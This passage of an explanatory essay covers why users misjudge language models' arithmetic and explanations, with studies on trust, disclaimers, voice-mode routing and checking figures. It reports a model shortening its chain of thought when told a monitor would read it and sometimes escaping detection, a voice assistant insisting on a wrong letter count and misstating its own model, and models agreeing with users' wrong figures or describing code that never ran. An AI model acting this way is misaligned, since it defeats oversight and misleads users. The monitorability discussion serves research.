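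*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested explanations in a harder setting. It asked two Qwen models to explain unusual behaviour or mistakes on open-ended prompts, and the explanations didn't help other models predict what the Qwen models would do on altered prompts. After extra training, the Qwen models made specific and confident statements about what would change their behaviour, but many were wrong. In the heart disease task, every possible reason is in the patient's description, so the explainer only has to pick the important ones. Open-ended prompts and sums don't list the possible reasons, and to explain a sum, the model would have to describe a method that appears nowhere in the question.

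### Proof and history

An explanation can justify an answer without describing what caused it. A published proof, for example, usually leaves out its author's failed attempts. Haiku's explanation of 36 + 59 is a sound justification, because each step is correct, the steps lead to 95, and a reader can confirm this without knowing anything about the network. Haiku did the sum another way, but that doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether 95 is right.

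Knowing the cause of an answer helps a user predict how the model will do on other sums. The method in the graph doesn't extend to ten-digit numbers by repeating the same steps, as carrying does, so a user who believes that Haiku carries digits could misjudge how it will do on them.

The cosine answers misdescribe how Haiku got its values, and they are also poor justifications for those values. When Haiku says a value came from a calculator, the reader has no steps to check. When it works backwards from the user's suggestion, its agreement with the user doesn't confirm the answer, even though it looks independent.

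### When the written steps do the work

On difficult problems, a model may be unable to reach the answer without writing out intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that in a standard transformer, any sufficiently long series of dependent steps has to pass through the written text at some point, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. Such text can't be a story that the model adds afterwards, because later steps depend on it, as they do when a model writes out partial products.

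*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarises work by Emmons and colleagues and by Sydney Von Arx, who found that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform well. On easier problems, the model may write reasoning that it doesn't use to reach its answer. Boppana and colleagues found that models often keep writing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

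Even if a model needs its written steps to reach an answer, they may not describe how it got there. Adding an irrelevant count to the prompt made Claude Opus 4.5 better at competition problems, so written steps could also help for reasons unrelated to what they say. The strongest evidence that a model uses what a step says is therefore an experiment in which someone changes the step and the answer changes to match.

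Models also need written reasoning for fewer problems than before. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning switched off, could do far more tasks than earlier models, including tasks that require answering immediately with a number. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts its time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, a rough estimate because the existing questions were too short to measure Astra properly.

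Astra also has more control over what it writes. In one of OpenAI's evaluations, telling Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought could make it shorten the text disproportionately, and it occasionally escaped detection as a result. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide the reasoning for a hard task inside unrelated text. According to Davies and Bearman, Google has also described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, although its reasoning is still readable.

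## How users misjudge what a model can do

If a neighbour can explain long multiplication clearly, you can reasonably trust them to multiply 347 by 286. People usually learn the explanation by practising the method, so someone who has one skill tends to have the other. A language model can have one without the other, as happened with the Tower of Hanoi. Few users test whether the two skills go together in the model they use, and most assume they do because that holds for people.

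### From one answer to the next

People often infer what someone can do from something else they know about that person. If a friend is fussy about other people's grammar, you might expect the friend to write good sentences, an example from MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people*. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make such inferences about language models. Participants in an online survey, which didn't name any model, read a question and estimated how likely a model was to answer it correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The survey collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 tasks including law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

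For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the second question changed nobody's mind. When people did revise their estimates, they did so in fairly regular ways. Given one pair that changed people's minds and one that didn't, BERT, a small language model trained on the survey, correctly identified which was which 81 per cent of the time. It also predicted that people would change their minds 46 per cent of the time after seeing a wrong answer, compared with 32 per cent after seeing a right one.

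One of the published failures involves arithmetic. People who saw a model correctly answer an economics question, about how saving and spending change with income, became more confident that it could also work out

((−8 × 1 × −1 + −5) + (−2 − −3 + 1 × −7))

which is −3. Llama-2 70B got the economics right and the sum wrong. Someone who understands the economics can almost certainly do the sum, so the inference would have been safe with a person.

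This kind of inference can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and a more capable one that can also do multivariable calculus but fails at the easier single-variable kind. A user who gives the first model only arithmetic gets no wrong answers. But a user who sees the second model do multivariable calculus may trust it with all three subjects, and if the questions are evenly divided among them, a third of the answers will be wrong.

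To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers scored eight of them, from about 2023, on how well people's expectations matched the results. If $y$ is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and $b$ is the probability people give to its being right, then the score for one question is

$$yb + \alpha(1-y)(1-b)$$

and the average is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to the questions the model gets wrong. With $\alpha = 1$, GPT-4 had the best score, 0.569. With $\alpha = 99$, which represents a user who needs to be 99 per cent sure before relying on a model, GPT-4 had the worst, 0.379. The best score then was 0.392, for Alpaca, a far smaller model.

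Vafa and colleagues conclude that more capable models can do worse when mistakes have serious consequences. The idea is plausible, but a difference of 0.013 is weak evidence for it, especially as the scores come from 500 sampled pairs of questions and use BERT's estimates of people's beliefs. The level of the scores is more informative. With $\alpha = 99$, almost the whole score depends on questions the model got wrong. All eight models scored near 0.38, which means that people would have given those wrong answers a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right.

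In an experiment that Raux (2023) registered as *Human learning about AI performance*, participants solved multiple-choice questions from standardised maths tests, then earned money for predicting how well ChatGPT or another person would do. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports that participants relied heavily on how hard a task was for people, even when that had nothing to do with ChatGPT's success, and kept doing so after seeing many of its results. This leads people to trust a model too much on questions they find easy and too little on questions they find hard. Making the AI seem less human reduced the excessive trust.

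Seeing a model's results corrects users' misjudgments only slowly. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

### Longer explanations, more trust

A model assigns a probability to each token, but users see only the words. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much information users miss as a result. The 301 participants, all in the United States, each judged 40 answers. The answers to academic multiple-choice questions came from GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and the answers to trivia questions came from a version of GPT-4o. Participants read the question and the model's explanation, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers calculated the model's confidence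 from its token probabilities.

The table shows the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's confidence | Participants' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

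Participants also overestimated how often the models were right on the multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may partly explain this. The researchers aimed for a similar number at each level of model confidence, which left GPT-3.5 with only 55 per cent right, so a participant who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, but most participants knew little about the subjects, and specialists might have done better.

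In a second experiment, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and came in three lengths. For GPT-3.5, the long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest, at about nine words, contained only the answer and the statement of confidence. The longer the explanation, the more participants trusted it. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones after reading a long explanation (0.54) than after reading one of the briefest (0.57).

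People also responded sensibly to wording, trusting answers less when they began "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's real confidence, participants were much better at judging the answers. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve. In 82 per cent of responses they had chosen the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. Learning that an answer is doubtful doesn't tell you the right one, though if the question is a sum, you can work it out with a calculator.

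### Looking for mistakes in a calculation

Wrong calculations can get past people who know the subject and are looking for errors. *VArsity* (2025) describes a class of 30 power engineering students who examined a solution by OpenAI's o1 to a standard electrical power problem. The solution contained three errors.

| Errors found | Students |
| --- | --- |
| All three | 11 |
| Two | 5 |
| One | 7 |
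| None | 7 |

This was one problem in one class, but the students had training in the field and a reason to be suspicious, and most users of a chat assistant have neither. Even a second calculation is a weak check if it is likely to repeat the first one's mistake. One student solved the problem before looking at the model's solution, got the same wrong answer, and was then unsure how to proceed.

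In a small study for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), participants answered questions with ChatGPT's help in two rounds. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, but participants changed their answer between rounds in only 3 of 47. They said ChatGPT's explanations were important for judging its reliability. A larger experiment in the same work, as summarised in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the response cited sources or its explanation contradicted itself.

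Users may also consult a model without having meant to. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) compared people's predictions about whether they would use AI for various small tasks with what people did. Almost nobody expected to use it to work out what day it will be in two days if today is Monday, but more than 21 per cent of participants did. Users who don't notice how often they ask AI will find it hard to double-check its answers when it matters, even if they have resolved to.

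### Whether warnings help

Most chat products display a warning that the model can make mistakes. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) found calculation errors in an AI teaching assistant for computer science courses. The assistant's web page displayed such a warning, but the researchers doubt that it helped much, because students may lack the time or ability to verify every response, and those who are confused are least likely to spot a mistake.

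In the experiment closest to the case of wrong numbers, 400 participants solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images with a model's advice. The experiment tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of tokens with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* reports that each method reduced reliance on wrong advice in some conditions, but none generally made people better at following good advice and rejecting bad. Some participants became more confident after relying on the model when they shouldn't have, or ignoring it when it was right. *PaperTrail* (2026), in what appears to be a summary of the same experiment, evaluates the simple disclaimer more favorably and says that the other two methods often took more time.

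A disclaimer under every answer doesn't help users tell right answers from wrong ones, so at best it lowers trust in both. Showing the model's uncertainty could work better, because it varies from answer to answer. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The other groups saw either a single score for the whole response, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on individual words.

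Shading the words made people agree with the model more. Scores for each step left agreement unchanged but made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided, as though the answers had already been checked. No display reliably improved accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the questions may have been too hard. They also kept cases where the model was confidently wrong, to reflect the uncertainty estimates available now, so the experiment is weak evidence about what accurate estimates would do. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that accurate estimates would at least help people judge an answer.

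A word's probability is a poor guide to whether it is correct. If a model assigns a very high probability to a wrong digit, shading that marks low-probability tokens will leave that digit unmarked.

### One chat window, several ways to answer

An assistant asked to multiply 347 by 286 may answer at once, write out its reasoning first, run a line of code or pass the question to another model. The chance of an error differs greatly between these methods, but they can all give the same five-digit answer. A user who sees one correct answer doesn't know which method they tested, and the assistant may use a different one for the next question.

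ChatGPT's voice mode shows how confusing this can get. Until July 2026, it used a model from the time of GPT-4o (Willison, 2026). OpenAI then introduced GPT-Live-1, which can listen and speak at the same time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), this model handles the conversation itself and passes on questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work. At launch, those questions went to GPT-5.5. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) describes routing queries to OpenAI's best models as a headline feature of the new voice mode.

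On 13 September a content creator called Husk posted a clip in which he asked ChatGPT Voice how many times the letter "e" appears in "seventeen". It answered three, and did not change its answer after spelling the word correctly, with all four, or after Husk repeatedly objected. It also told him that its underlying model was GPT-6. *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an OpenAI employee replied to the clip, saying that the voice mode was still running on GPT-Live-1, an older model that could have delegated the question to a stronger one but hadn't. Husk asked why it wouldn't delegate when a user was pushing back, and the employee called this a good point.

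So asking the product which model was answering would have misled a careful user. The handover can also fail, because GPT-Live-1 itself decides when to call on another model for deeper reasoning, and counting the letters in a word hardly seems to require that. The voice model will therefore answer questions that seem easy itself, including ones it gets wrong.

Two people who both use "ChatGPT Voice" may be using different versions or settings. Free users get a smaller version, GPT-Live-1 mini, by default, and the Instant, Medium and High settings change how much reasoning the background model does. Other companies can build GPT-Live-1 into their own apps, where it delegates to whichever models and tools they pair it with, according to OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026). The product also changes quickly. *OpenAI just upgraded ChatGPT Voice in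 three ways* (Hall, 2026) describes another set of improvements that OpenAI released ten days after the clip.

### What unchecked figures have cost

In the best-documented expensive case, a law firm relied on a number that looked calculated. Michael Cuddy, a New York lawyer, asked ChatGPT to calculate his hourly billing rate, and his firm cited the result to support a $113,500 bill it submitted to a court. Fortune (2024) reports that the judge halved the bill. He found the $550 hourly rate well above what was reasonable and noted that the firm hadn't identified the data behind ChatGPT's conclusions or shown that the data were real.

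The problem was that ChatGPT may have given a plausible rate without calculating it, leaving no calculation to check. Nobody showed that it had made an arithmetic mistake. The judge might have cut such a high bill anyway, so we can't attribute the whole loss to ChatGPT.

Other reported losses have less to do with arithmetic. Two Romanian taxpayers paid penalties and interest after following wrong advice from chatbots, according to OECD's *Romanian Taxpayers Penalized After Relying on AI Chatbot for Tax Advice* (2026). OECD's *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation* (2026) reports that an automated trading program misread a request for a small donation and sent a stranger its entire holding of a cryptocurrency, worth $441,000. Clear cases of someone losing money to a wrong sum are hard to find. They may be rare, but people who catch such an error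 have little reason to publicise it, and a slightly wrong figure in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed for years.

Another risk is that a model may accept a wrong figure from the user. Testers asked several chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for a tax-free British savings account, when the real limit was £20,000. According to the AI Incident Database, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not correct the figure. No one lost money in this test, but any plan for dividing the £25,000 between accounts would have been bad advice, even with correct arithmetic.

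An employment tribunal in Leeds handled AI-assisted figures more carefully. Legal Futures' *“AI has its limits”, tribunal tells ex-Axiom Ince employee* reports that a former employee of a law firm used AI to draft a schedule of his losses. The judge remarked that AI "has its limitations" and accepted the entries for his new earnings, his pension and the cost of a car, which his oral evidence supported.

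### Expecting too little

Landymore took the "seventeen" clip as a reminder that chatbots are "as prone as ever" to getting simple questions wrong, though the same article reports that GPT-6 hadn't answered the question. This generalizes one model's failure to every model, which is the reverse of the earlier mistake of crediting a model with skills it hasn't shown.

The slogan "It only predicts words" also leads users to misjudge models. It is equally true of weak and strong base models, so it can't help a user tell them apart. Without written working, GPT-5.2 got most four-digit products wrong and GPT-5.5 got nearly all of them right. A user who had tried GPT-5.2 and used the slogan to explain its errors would have expected GPT-5.5 to fail too, and would have been even more wrong about an assistant that can run code.

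People also quickly give up on a machine after seeing it make a mistake. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people who had watched an algorithm make forecasts became less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. BERT's predictions in the survey by Vafa and colleagues are consistent with this, since a model's wrong answers changed people's minds more often than its right ones.

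Trusting a model too little can do harm. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) illustrates this with a randomised study in which doctors and ChatGPT worked on complex case histories. In the best-known trial of this kind, published by Ethan Goh and colleagues in 2024, doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent, compared with 74 per cent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Distrust is probably only part of the reason the doctors gained so little from GPT-4, because the researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors had to write their own.

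Unnecessary checking wastes time, though this is a smaller problem than trusting a wrong answer. If a figure has a 1 in 50 chance of being wrong, and an error would cost £1,000, a check that catches it is worth up to £20 of somebody's time. A glance may be enough for the number of tiles in a bathroom, but a tax return needs a more careful check.

### Checking a figure that matters

The first step in checking an answer is to find out whether the assistant ran code. Many products let the user open a record of the code and its output. The software around the model produces this record, so it is much better evidence than a statement in the reply, because models have sometimes described running code that never ran. If there is a record, the next step is to check the formula and the numbers that went into it.

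If there is no record, users can recompute the figure with a calculator or spreadsheet, which takes seconds for a single product. For a long table, they can recompute the totals and a few rows, starting with those that affect a decision. Taking the inputs from the original documents, not the reply, avoids repeating any number the model misread.

Recomputing with the same formula won't reveal that the formula is wrong, but changing the numbers can. Suppose a model gives £1,416.67 as the monthly payment on a £200,000 loan over 25 years at 4.5 per cent a year. The right figure is £1,111.66. The model's formula charges interest on the full £200,000 for all 25 years, although the borrower repays part of the debt every month.

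| Question | Right method | Model's method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original loan | £1,111.66 | £1,416.67 |
| Twice the loan | £2,223.33 | £2,833.33 |
| No interest | £666.67 | £666.67 |
| £100 over two months, at 1% a month | £50.75 | £51.00 |

Doubling the loan should double the payment, and both methods pass that test. Both also pass with no interest, where the payment is £200,000 divided by 300 months. A good variation is one whose answer you can work out without the model. The tiny loan exposes the mistake because you can follow it by hand. If you borrow £100 at 1% a month, you owe £101 after one month. You pay £50.75, which leaves £50.25. A month's interest brings that back to £50.75, so the second payment clears the debt.

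You can test a model's arithmetic by giving it sums with known answers, as long and as complicated as the ones you need. One right answer is very weak evidence. Even a model that is wrong one time in ten will get 20 in a row right about 12 per cent of the time. If the product or its settings differ between the test and the real work, you may be testing a different model.

A model's explanation doesn't show that its answer is right, however long the explanation is, but users can check any arithmetic in it, such as 347 × 80 = 27,760, with a calculator. Asking the model to review its answer helps only somewhat. In *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* (Rosidi, 2026), a review pass corrected a row count but approved two wrong conclusions.
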